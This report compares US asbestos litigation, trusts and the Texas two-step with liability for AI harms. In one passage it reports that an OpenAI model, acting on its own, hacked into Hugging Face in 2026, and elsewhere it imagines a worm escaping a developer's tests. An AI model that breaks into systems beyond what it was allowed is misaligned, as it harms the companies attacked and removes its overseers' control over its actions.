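# Asbestos Litigation and Bankruptcy Trusts as an Analogy for AI Harms

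## Asbestos litigation and the comparisons made with AI

Asbestos litigation consists of lawsuits by people with asbestos-related injuries against companies that mined asbestos, made products from it or used it. In the United States it began in the 1960s and continues today. The research organization RAND called it the country's longest-running mass tort litigation in the 2005 monograph *Asbestos Litigation*. The diseases can take about 40 years to appear, so claims kept arriving long after most companies had stopped using asbestos. The cost of the claims drove dozens of companies into bankruptcy. Since at least 2019, writers on artificial intelligence have compared it with asbestos, though they do not all mean the same thing by the comparison.

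### Legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for money, called damages. Most torts that matter here involve negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain that companies owe this duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, including people they have no contact with. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. US courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and in varying degrees to the makers of defective products. Damages normally cover the victim's loss, but courts can add punitive damages to punish very bad conduct and discourage others from it.

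A mass tort is a set of civil claims by many people who say the same product or conduct injured them. A latent harm is an injury that appears long after the exposure that caused it. Latent harms leave the defendant with long-tail liability, meaning that claims arrive years or decades after the conduct. Future claimants are people who will eventually sue but are still healthy and have no claim to file today.

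A company that faces more claims than it can manage may file under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganize its debts and keep operating. Filing halts the lawsuits against the company while it works out a plan with its creditors.

### How the litigation grew

Asbestos is durable and resists fire, and American workplaces used it widely through the early 1970s, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a condensed version of the RAND monograph. Tens of millions of workers came into contact with it. Inhaled fibers can cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that has no other known cause. They can also cause lung cancer and asbestosis, a chronic lung disease. Many more people develop scarring or thickening of the lining of the lungs, which shows up on an X-ray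 but may never affect their daily lives.

One of the first personal injury suits reached a federal court in Texas in 1967, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999). Significant victories came only in the 1970s, after a federal appeals court applied strict liability to latent injuries in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Lawyers in several states also persuaded courts to let the manufacturers' own employees sue, although workers' compensation, a system of fixed benefits for injuries at work, normally replaces such suits. Few lawyers took the risk of bringing these early cases, which were expensive. They had to prove that asbestos caused the disease and that the defendant's product had harmed the worker, against large companies that could afford to fight for years.

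By the mid-1980s, RAND reports, law firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants had cut their costs by filing claims in large numbers and negotiating over the whole group at once. Defendants often agreed to pay something for the weak claims to dispose of the strong ones, and some reportedly paid a few hundred dollars for virtually every claim without looking closely at the facts. To find more clients, the firms promoted mass medical screenings at or near workplaces. The business became concentrated, with ten firms handling a quarter of the annual filings against major defendants in 1985 and three quarters a decade later.

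Defendants that had received 10,000 to 20,000 claims a year in the early 1990s were receiving three to five times as many by 2000. Most of the growth came from people without cancer, who made up more than 90 percent of new claimants by the end of the decade. Some evidence suggests that most of them had no functional impairment when they filed. Lawyers on both sides worried that paying these claimants could leave too little money for people who later became seriously ill.

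The claims also spread to companies that had little to do with asbestos, partly because earlier defendants went bankrupt. Suits against Johns-Manville, until then the lead defendant, stopped when it filed for Chapter 11 in 1982, as did suits against scores of other companies that filed from the late 1990s. Plaintiffs' lawyers then sought more money from the remaining defendants and searched for new ones. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies that had faced substantial numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy, almost half of them since the start of 2000. By the end of 2002, claimants had named at least 8,400 defendants, and 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification contained at least one. Many of the newer claims came from people in textile, paper, glass and food plants who had not handled asbestos but had worked where it was in the air.

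RAND's researchers thought that this spread, besides costing money, weakened tort law's ability to deter harmful conduct, because managers who believe that liability has little to do with what their own company did have no reason to change anything.

About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims through 2002, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Roughly $30 billion of that, or 42 cents of each dollar, reached the claimants. Another 31 cents went to defense costs, and 27 cents went to the claimants' lawyers and expenses. These figures are estimates because the United States keeps no national register of asbestos claims, and RAND had to assemble much of its data from confidential records that defendants and insurers held.

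The rating agency AM Best, using data to the end of 2024, puts the insurance industry's ultimate net asbestos losses at $100 billion. That sum covers only insurers and includes future payments, so it is not simply an update of RAND's $70 billion. The law firm Weitz & Luxenberg reports that KCIC, a consultancy that counts new suits each year, had found 4,244 for 2025 by the end of January 2026, with filings up 5.8 percent on the previous year. Many suits now concern asbestos in baby powder and cosmetics, with Johnson & Johnson and Avon among the defendants, according to Legal Newsline. A single complaint often names dozens or hundreds of companies. The actuarial firm Milliman estimates that 60 to 80 percent of the claims against these companies may be dismissed, but each company still has to respond.

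### The failure to settle everything at once

In most mass torts, the parties negotiate a settlement of all or most claims once they understand how many injuries there are. Asbestos lawyers and judges tried to do the same. A committee of federal judges reported in 1991 that trials were too long, that courts were repeatedly deciding the same issues, and that "future claimants may lose altogether". The committee wanted Congress to create a national compensation scheme, but Congress did not act. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the first of two decisions that ended attempts to reach such a settlement through the courts.

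The *Amchem* settlement grew out of an attempt to manage existing asbestos cases. A judicial panel sent all the federal cases that had not reached trial to one court in Pennsylvania, where a consortium of 20 former asbestos manufacturers negotiated with leading plaintiffs' lawyers. The two sides settled those lawyers' existing cases privately. They also agreed on terms for future claimants and presented this second agreement to the court as a class action, in which a few named people represent a large group and can bind its members. The group, which may have included millions of people, was everyone who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos through their own work or that of someone in their household and had not yet filed a claim.

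Under the agreement, nearly all of them would lose the right to sue. In return, they could claim payments within a range set for each disease. These ranges would not rise with inflation, and the companies would pay only a limited number of claims for each disease each year. People with lung plaques but no physical impairment would get nothing, even in states whose law allowed them to recover damages.

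The Supreme Court rejected the deal. Members of the class differed too much in their exposure, illnesses and legal rights to be covered by a single case. Their interests also conflicted. People who were already sick wanted generous payments immediately, while people who were still healthy needed a fund that would last for decades and keep its value. The same representatives had bargained for both. The Court also doubted that any notice could properly reach such a large, undefined group, though it did not need to decide the point. The same problems can arise with any latent harm, because an early settlement divides money between people who know they are ill and people who may not know they are at risk.

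*Ortiz* concerned one company, Fibreboard, which was mainly a timber business but had made asbestos products from the 1920s to 1971. By 1988 it had nearly exhausted the insurance it could count on and was fighting two insurers over old policies. The parties agreed to settle for $1.535 billion. The two insurers would pay $1.525 billion and Fibreboard would pay $10 million, all but $500,000 of which would come from other insurance. Nobody in the class could opt out. The lawyers justified this by arguing that the money was a limited fund, fixed and too small to pay everyone, so no claimant should be able to take more than a fair share by suing alone.

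The U.S. Supreme Court held that the parties had not shown that anything except their own agreement limited the fund. The lower courts had accepted the negotiated value of the disputed insurance without assessing it independently. The class also left out as many as a third of the likely claimants, including 45,000 whose cases some of the same lawyers had settled separately, and it again put people with conflicting interests under common representation. Fibreboard, which the lower courts had valued at $235 million, would have kept almost all of its net worth. The Court noted this but did not decide whether it was enough to defeat the settlement.

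After the two decisions, filings surged and many of the traditional lead defendants went bankrupt. Reform was left to Congress, where members had introduced at least 15 bills since the 1970s. The most ambitious would have moved asbestos claims out of the courts and into a $140 billion fund financed by manufacturers, insurers and other businesses, with the Department of Labor in charge of payments. The Senate blocked it on February 14, 2006, when it received 58 of the 60 votes needed to overcome a budget objection, according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Kills $140 Billion Asbestos Fund Over Budget Rule* (2006). Two more supporters would have brought the total to 60, but one was absent because his wife was ill, and the other, the majority leader, had switched to "no" only so that he could call for another vote.

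The bill's opponents disagreed about what was wrong with it. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, said it put a few large companies ahead of sick people, and some conservatives feared that taxpayers would have to rescue the fund if it ran short. Insurers, who were to contribute $46 billion, worried that even this would not end their liability. Much of the argument depended on the cost of future claims, which nobody knew. Forecasts made in the early 1980s had already differed widely. For 1985 to 2009, a study under contract to the Department of Labor projected about 229,000 asbestos-related cancer deaths among exposed workers, while one under contract to Johns-Manville projected about 40,000 cases. RAND researchers later checked the higher forecast for mesothelioma alone and found it fairly close to the actual rates.

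### What people mean when they compare AI with asbestos

The best-known comparisons concern how widely AI has spread and how hard it will be to remove. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, made one at a medical conference in Boston on June 18, 2019. *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) notes the talk, and HealthExec quotes Zittrain as saying, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos." He meant that hospitals would find it everywhere without having decided to install it, and might discover harmful effects only when it was too late to remove it all. He also warned that AI is easy to fool. A later article, excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, gives the example of an image program that labeled a slightly altered picture of a cat as guacamole.

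Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of the technology industry, uses the image more often and more angrily. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), on his site Pluralistic, he called AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He argued that companies would replace workers with AI that could not do their jobs, then lose the AI as well when investors stopped paying for the models, long after the workers had gone. In *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), he applied the image to software. Programs need constant repair as the systems around them change, and he expects AI to produce far more code than anyone can maintain, leaving later generations to earn a living from "digital asbestos removal". This prediction assumes that people will do the repairs, but AI agents can now rewrite large programs, so the job may prove much easier than stripping insulation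 out of a building.

Both writers are mainly describing dependence. Faulty software that a hospital or an airline cannot remove may be very expensive, but how hard it is to remove does not determine whether an injured person can sue or whether anyone can pay. A product that is easy to withdraw can still leave decades of claims. Who would pay for AI harms depends instead on whether AI, like asbestos, causes delayed harm that its makers knew about and creates liabilities larger than the money available to meet them.

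The 1991 judges' committee wrote that companies knew of the danger of asbestos in the 1930s, exposed millions of people in the 1940s and 1950s, and faced a flood of lawsuits from the 1970s. Zittrain's remark about latent effects covers the delay but makes no accusation about what AI developers know. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many AI experts warn of serious misuse and many developers acknowledge the possibility, which would help a plaintiff argue that such harm was foreseeable. Their point is about tort law in general. Asbestos manufacturers also knew of a danger, but plaintiffs proved that several of them had hidden what they knew from their workers, whereas the warnings about AI are public.

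A company's liabilities can exceed its means without any delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim can collect no more than the defendant has, so the threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to guard against harms that would cost more than it is worth. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. They imagine, for example, a computer worm that escapes from a developer's tests and damages millions of machines. Cristian Trout, who writes about insurance for AI, also refers to asbestos when discussing such losses. But asbestos companies reached their limits through hundreds of thousands of claims over decades, during which they could settle, sue their insurers and reorganize, whereas an AI developer might owe more than it has after a single event.

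## Delayed injury, proof of cause and what companies knew

### Proving the cause of an asbestos disease

Asbestos fibers are thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung, and the body cannot clear all of them. The ones that stay cause inflammation and scarring and can damage the DNA of nearby cells. Cancer develops only after such damage has built up over decades.

A delay this long conflicts with the time limits on lawsuits. A plaintiff normally has a few years from the injury to sue, and almost every asbestos claim would fail if that period began with the exposure. Most states therefore start the period when the victim discovers the disease or reasonably should have. Some states also have a statute of repose, which ends liability for a product a fixed number of years after its sale, even if nobody has fallen ill yet. Several legislatures made exceptions to these statutes for asbestos.

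Cause was harder to prove, though less so for mesothelioma, which lawyers call a signature disease because the diagnosis is almost enough on its own to show that asbestos was responsible. When a smoker who also installed asbestos insulation develops lung cancer, by contrast, nothing in the tumor shows whether smoking or asbestos caused it, so experts have to argue from statistics about how much each raises the risk.

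Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He later developed mesothelioma and died before his case came to trial. The main difficulty in his case was identifying the company responsible, because he had worked with many companies' products and nobody could tell whose dust had made him ill. He sued 11 manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the appeals court reasoned that the damage was cumulative and that each exposure could have added to it, so a jury could find that every defendant had caused some of the injury. Because nobody could divide the injury into shares, each defendant was liable for all of it.

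Later courts set limits on this reasoning. Many require evidence that the plaintiff worked regularly, over a long period, near the particular defendant's product. California's Supreme Court decided in 1997 that a cancer victim need not prove that one company's fibers started the tumor, only that exposure to them contributed substantially to the risk. Under the ordinary test, plaintiffs must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing, and few asbestos plaintiffs with cancer could have done so. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, describes asbestos in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as by far the most significant example in practice of courts relaxing the rules on proof of cause. Ramakrishnan expects courts to show some of the same flexibility toward people injured by AI.

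### Four kinds of AI harm

Courts are already considering suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot. These cases have little in common with most asbestos claims, because the death may come within months of the first conversation, there is usually only one company to sue, and a transcript may record every exchange. The dispute is about what else was happening in the person's life. In the best-known case, brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI has responded, as Ramakrishnan notes, that he was already mentally ill. In that respect the case resembles an asbestos claim over a smoker's lung cancer, where smoking could be the cause, more than one over mesothelioma.

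Plaintiffs who claim that a developer was negligent in skipping a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims because nobody can trace a model's answer back through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often accept weak proof of cause when the proof of carelessness is strong. He cites a 1962 case in which a ship's captain refused to turn back for a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court made the shipowner pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the crewman.

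Gradual harm to children's development would be much closer to asbestos. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has eroded users' critical thinking skills and addicted minors, and eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over some of the same concerns, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). If years of chatbot use do weaken children's reasoning or friendships, the damage could take as long to show as asbestosis. But it would have no signature disease, because schools, families, phones and social media affect the same abilities. As chatbots spread, researchers will also find it harder to recruit children who have not used them. A child may use several companies' models, and companies replace models so often that the one responsible may no longer be available for testing. The reasoning in *Borel* would not help until someone had shown that chatbots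 cause this harm, as medicine had already done for asbestos.

A state suing over deceptive marketing has an easier task than a family, because it has to prove that the company misled the public but doesn't have to trace one child's difficulties to one product.

The delay could be just as long if an AI agent writes a flaw into a company's software and a criminal exploits it ten years later. By then the flaw, like insulation inside walls, might be in thousands of places. But its origin could be far easier to prove, because programmers keep a history of changes to their code, which may show when the faulty lines appeared and which tool wrote them. The AI developer would have other defenses, including that its customer had ten years to check the code and that the criminal chose to attack. A statute of repose might also have ended the claim, if a court counted the software as a product. Tort law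 also gives little protection against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on security. At present the company could not recover that money from the developer in tort.

Victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic started with the help of AI would know within hours or weeks that they had been harmed. They would then have to prove that the attacker used a particular model and could not have succeeded without it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have a log of how the attacker used it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy and there may be no record. Such a disaster would resemble asbestos mainly in the number of victims and the chance that their claims would exceed the developer's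 assets.

### What the asbestos companies hid

By 1935, doctors had described asbestosis in medical journals. That year, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the large manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to write about the disease. Simpson had previously asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject. He wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that the disease should receive as little publicity as possible. Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the letters in 1977, and the following year a South Carolina judge ordered a new trial because of them.

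The companies also controlled research. From 1936 a group of them paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on the condition that they decide what to publish. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told them that most of a small group of mice had developed lung tumors after inhaling asbestos. The experiment lacked proper controls, so it did not prove that asbestos caused cancer, but it was a strong reason to investigate further. Gardner died in 1946, and the sponsors had the references to cancer removed before the laboratory published its results in 1951.

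Plaintiffs did not always need this evidence to win compensation. In *Borel*, decided four years before the letters surfaced, the court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to test their products and warn users about any danger they could reasonably have discovered, so ignorance of a danger was a poor defense.

Proof of actual knowledge mattered most for punitive damages, which a jury can generally award when a defendant knew of a serious risk and consciously disregarded it. In 1986, New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against Johns-Manville even though the victim's claim for compensation rested on strict liability, which required no proof of fault.

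### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that the company already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. They also accuse OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of moving up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google product by one day. They say this cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

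OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before and after release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found no cases in which a developer had defended itself by claiming that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. He suggests that this defense would invite punitive damages, since the company would be admitting that it had released something it could not make safe. OpenAI comes closer to this defense in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But that argument concerns one user's intentions, and asbestos makers had no equivalent because their product was dangerous whatever the buyer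 intended.

Florida's own suit is mainly about what OpenAI told the public. The state attorney general's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT was dangerous and still advertised it to families as safe for teenagers. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged suicides, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A federal judge has since sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

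In September, Florida asked the state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The Raine case is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a larger proceeding in San Francisco. At the end of January 2026, a judge there agreed to coordinate lawsuits from several California counties, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits, though later accounts give 12. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), eight of them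 appear in the motion for coordination, and five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. The result does not bind anyone outside the proceeding, whereas the *Amchem* settlement would have bound future claimants. By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's local news report *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That is far fewer than the thousands of asbestos suits people file every year.

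*Borel* applied a form of strict liability that covers only products, so whether the ruling helps these families depends partly on whether a chatbot is a product. In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida held that it is, but Ramakrishnan describes the question as unsettled.

### Public warnings

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that doing so endangers the public and breaks California's law against unfair business practices. Because they seek to prevent future harm, they do not have to trace a past injury to its source, as Borel did.

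Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including statements by chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX about AI's potential to destroy civilization. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

Unlike Simpson's letters, these statements were public. Because asbestos companies kept quiet, workers did not know to protect themselves, and doctors and legislators had less reason to look for the disease. Executives who talk openly about catastrophe give everyone a chance to respond, but their candor does not excuse a company that goes ahead anyway. Punitive damages depend on conscious disregard of a risk. To prove that a company was aware of the risk, a plaintiff can use a television interview more easily than letters that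 stayed private for 42 years.

A general warning also does little for the people most at risk. Hearing Amodei's odds doesn't tell a parent whether a chatbot will discuss methods of suicide with a child. A hospital that loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer. A company can also be frank about the dangers of future AI while reassuring customers about the product it sells today, and Florida calls that reassurance deceptive.

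The closest AI equivalent to the Saranac affair would be a developer that found a specific harm in its own tests and kept the result to itself. The Raines say instead that OpenAI cut short the testing of GPT-4o that might have revealed the harm.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid studying their products' dangers. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates documents that a plaintiff can use to show both that the model causes harm and that the company knew. Proof that it knew exposes the company to punitive damages. Careful testing also helps a company prove that it took reasonable care, which gives it some reason to test. But a manager who expects bad results may prefer not to have them in writing. Legal scholars noticed this problem long ago in cases about toxic chemicals, and fear of claims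 may already have influenced the asbestos industry in the 1930s. Johns-Manville settled with 11 employees in 1933, after their lawyer promised not to bring any more such cases.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem matters more for AI because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies. Regulators can also demand tests and reports from makers of cars and chemicals. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against some dangerous uses, but he considers the existing rules far too weak.

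Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this problem and could make it worse. A company that must pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to hide its carelessness, but evidence of bad conduct would still lead juries to award punitive damages and larger sums for pain and suffering. Evidence about cause would become even more damaging, because a developer whose model was proved to have caused the injury could no longer avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

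He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them makes misuse more likely but also harder to trace, so the riskier choice offers some protection from lawsuits under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find the decision unreasonable, a worry that strict liability removes.

Weil argues for strict liability on a different ground. Some failures, Weil says, come from model behavior that no available precaution would have prevented, so a court would have no careless act to point to. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model that can fail this way can itself be careless. Even if Weil is right about this, the objection about evidence remains.

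Events in 2026 lend the argument some support. In July, an OpenAI model, acting on its own, hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states that sued OpenAI in October cited its admissions about the incident. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. AI companies' lawyers will certainly have noticed, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI will disclose less next time, and companies have other reasons to be open, including their reputations and the views of their own staff.

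Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that would require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, with government officials or independent experts checking that they do it properly. He also suggests changes to liability, such as extra damages for a developer that failed to look for a harm or report it, but doubts that these would be enough. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He says he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

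Mandatory testing would still produce documents that plaintiffs could use, and a reluctant company might design its tests to find as little as possible, so the outside checks matter. The asbestos companies could hide what Gardner found in his mice because they had paid for the experiment and nobody else had a right to see the results.

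## Bankruptcy trusts, future claimants and the Texas two-step

### The Johns-Manville trust

When Johns-Manville filed for Chapter 11 in August 1982, its assets still exceeded the debts on its books. But it faced about 12,500 lawsuits on behalf of more than 16,000 people, and its own studies predicted 50,000 to 100,000 more from people who had already inhaled its asbestos. The company estimated the total cost at about $2 billion.

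Filing for bankruptcy stopped the existing suits but did not settle what would happen to workers who fell ill in the 1990s or later. If the reorganization plan left them out, they could sue the company afterwards and perhaps bankrupt it again.

Burton Lifland, the bankruptcy judge in New York, appointed a lawyer to represent these future claimants. The plan he approved in 1986 created a trust to pay both them and people who were already ill. Manville gave the trust insurance money, cash, long-term notes, a large block of its own shares and a right to as much as 20 percent of its annual profits. Much of the victims' money therefore depended on the company doing well. In exchange for this funding, a channeling injunction sent all asbestos injury claims to the trust and barred suits against Manville, which went on selling building products.

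Investors were unsure that a judge could bind future claimants in this way. Congress removed most of the doubt in 1994 by adding §524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. The bill offered the procedure to any asbestos company with a "similarly overwhelming liability", according to the House report that Judge Niemeyer quotes in *Michael Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026).

The section copies much of the Manville plan. *Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts* and vLex's *Third Circuit Weighs In On Scope Of Section 524(g)(4) Injunction* describe most of its conditions:

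- The company must fund the trust at least partly with its own securities and a promise of future payments. The trust must own a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a subsidiary, or have the right to take them in specified circumstances.
- The court must find that the company is likely to face substantial future claims of uncertain number, size and timing, and that lawsuits outside the plan would threaten fair treatment of the victims.
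- The court must appoint a representative for future claimants and find the injunction fair to them.
- At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must support the plan.
- The trust must give "reasonable assurance" that it can pay similar present and future claims "in substantially the same manner".

The separate representative addresses one of the problems that defeated the *Amchem* settlement, in which the same people had bargained for both the sick and the healthy. Future claimants still have no vote, and those who do have reason to prefer a plan that pays generously at the start. Courts do enforce the section's conditions. In 2013 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge O'Scannlain, reversed approval of a plan for Plant Insulation, which had sold asbestos insulation, because the plan did not comply with the section.

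The injunction can also protect certain other parties, such as the company's owners, from claims that derive from the company's liability. This gives parent companies and insurers a reason to pay into the trust.

### What the trusts have paid

The number of asbestos trusts grew from 16 in 2000 to 60 in 2011, and their assets grew from $4.2 billion to almost $37 billion, according to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. From 1988 through 2010 the trusts paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, or roughly $5,300 a claim, although one person can claim from several trusts. GAO considers its totals conservative because it could not obtain every trust's records.

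Claiming from a trust is more like applying for a benefit than suing. The claimant submits medical records and evidence of exposure, such as a work history, and if the claim meets the trust's criteria, the trust pays a scheduled value for the disease. Only 2 or 3 percent of claims are reviewed individually, a process that can take account of factors such as dependents and suffering. Some trusts reserve 80 percent or more of each year's money for the most serious illnesses, so that large numbers of minor claims cannot use it up.

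Few trusts can afford to pay the full scheduled value, so trustees forecast future claims and set a payment percentage, the share of that value each claimant receives. They review the percentage from time to time. The median was 25 percent in a 2010 RAND study, and GAO found percentages ranging from 1.1 to 100.

The people who designed Manville's trust expected at most about 100,000 claims over its whole life, but it had received about 150,000 by 1990. The trust paid early claimants in full and ran short of cash within two years of opening, so a court halted payments. It resumed payments in 1995 at 10 percent of a claim's scheduled value and cut that to 5 percent in 2001. In the late 2010s it was paying 5.1 percent, or $17,850 on a mesothelioma claim scheduled at $350,000.

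When a trust underestimates future claims, people who claim later can receive less. Suppose a trust holds $1 billion and its trustees expect 30,000 claims of $100,000 each, or $3 billion in all. They set the payment percentage at 33.3 percent, so each claimant gets about $33,300. After 10,000 payments, the trust has about $667 million left. If another 40,000 claims then arrive instead of the expected 20,000, the trust can pay only about 16.7 percent, or $16,700 each, ignoring investment returns.

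With a correct forecast, all 50,000 people would have received $20,000 each. Instead, the first 10,000 keep an extra $13,300 each, and everyone after them receives $3,300 less. The trustees could avoid this by paying very little at first, but then people dying of mesothelioma would receive less so that the trust could save money for claims that might never come.

### How the two-step works

Manville took its whole business through bankruptcy, and its shareholders gave up most of their stake. The Texas two-step is an attempt to get the benefits of §524(g) without doing either. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building products company, was the first to try it, in 2017, when it had about 64,000 asbestos claims pending and had spent $558 million on such claims since 2014. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the steps in a 2025 opinion included in the Official Committee of Asbestos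 Claimants of Bestwall's *Appendix to Certiorari Petition* (2026).

On July 31, 2017, Georgia-Pacific used a Texas law that lets a company split into two and divide its assets and debts between them. A new Georgia-Pacific took most of the $28.3 billion business. The other company, Bestwall, took the asbestos liabilities, along with about $32 million in cash and a plaster manufacturer valued at $145 million. Under a funding agreement, Georgia-Pacific promised to pay Bestwall's bankruptcy costs and to cover the shortfall if Bestwall could not fully fund a trust.

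Bestwall filed for Chapter 11 in North Carolina that November. The filing automatically halted suits against Bestwall, and the bankruptcy judge then halted asbestos suits against Georgia-Pacific too, although it had not filed for bankruptcy. The remaining step is a plan that creates a trust and protects Georgia-Pacific permanently. Bestwall has not reached that step after nine years in bankruptcy.

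CertainTeed, another maker of building products, divided itself in the same way in 2019. It had been spending at least $100 million a year on asbestos claims and had about 60,000 pending. The company that took on those liabilities, DBMP, received $25 million in cash, a business worth about $150 million and a funding agreement with no upper limit. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to let three claimants take DBMP to trial while its bankruptcy continued.

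Niemeyer, writing for the majority, defends the procedure as quicker and fairer than thousands of separate lawsuits, because one court gathers all the claims and a trust treats future victims like present ones. He argues that the funding agreement leaves all of CertainTeed's assets available to victims, so the company did not protect "one single dollar". *Unlocking the Code*, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, also recommends bankruptcy as an efficient way to bring the claims and the money together.

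Judge King, who dissented, wrote that the court had become a "safe haven" for "ultra-wealthy corporations" that want to avoid a jury. One claimant, Michael Herlihy, spent about a decade sharpening saw blades from a CertainTeed pipe plant and learned in 2023 that he had mesothelioma. Public Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group, objects that Georgia-Pacific's victims are dying while their claims stay frozen.

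The two-step has been slow so far. Some of the delay comes from the claimants' own legal challenges, and Niemeyer points out that state courts would be slow as well. But delay hurts the claimants far more than the company. Georgia-Pacific carries on with its business while the suits against it are on hold, whereas mesothelioma usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. This puts the company in a strong bargaining position even if it has promised to pay whatever a trust needs.

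The funding agreements also face a challenge under fraudulent transfer law. A company can make a fraudulent transfer without intending to deceive anyone, if it moves assets out of its creditors' reach without getting fair value in return. In DBMP's case, the bankruptcy judge has accepted that a funding agreement can count as value but wants a trial on whether the division was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*.

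### The Johnson & Johnson and Bestwall cases

Johnson & Johnson has tried three times to use bankruptcy to settle claims that its talc caused cancer. In October 2021 it gave the liabilities to a new subsidiary, LTL Management, along with a funding agreement worth about $61.5 billion. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed in January 2023. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* quotes the court as finding that LTL "was not in financial distress" and so could not show that it had filed in good faith. LTL was not in distress because of the funding agreement, which was also what made the arrangement defensible to victims.

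LTL filed again within hours of the dismissal taking effect that April, with less funding and an offer of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed that case in July, again for lack of financial distress. Another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Texas in 2024. The judge rejected its plan in March 2025, partly because of flaws in the claimants' vote. Johnson & Johnson said it would return to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

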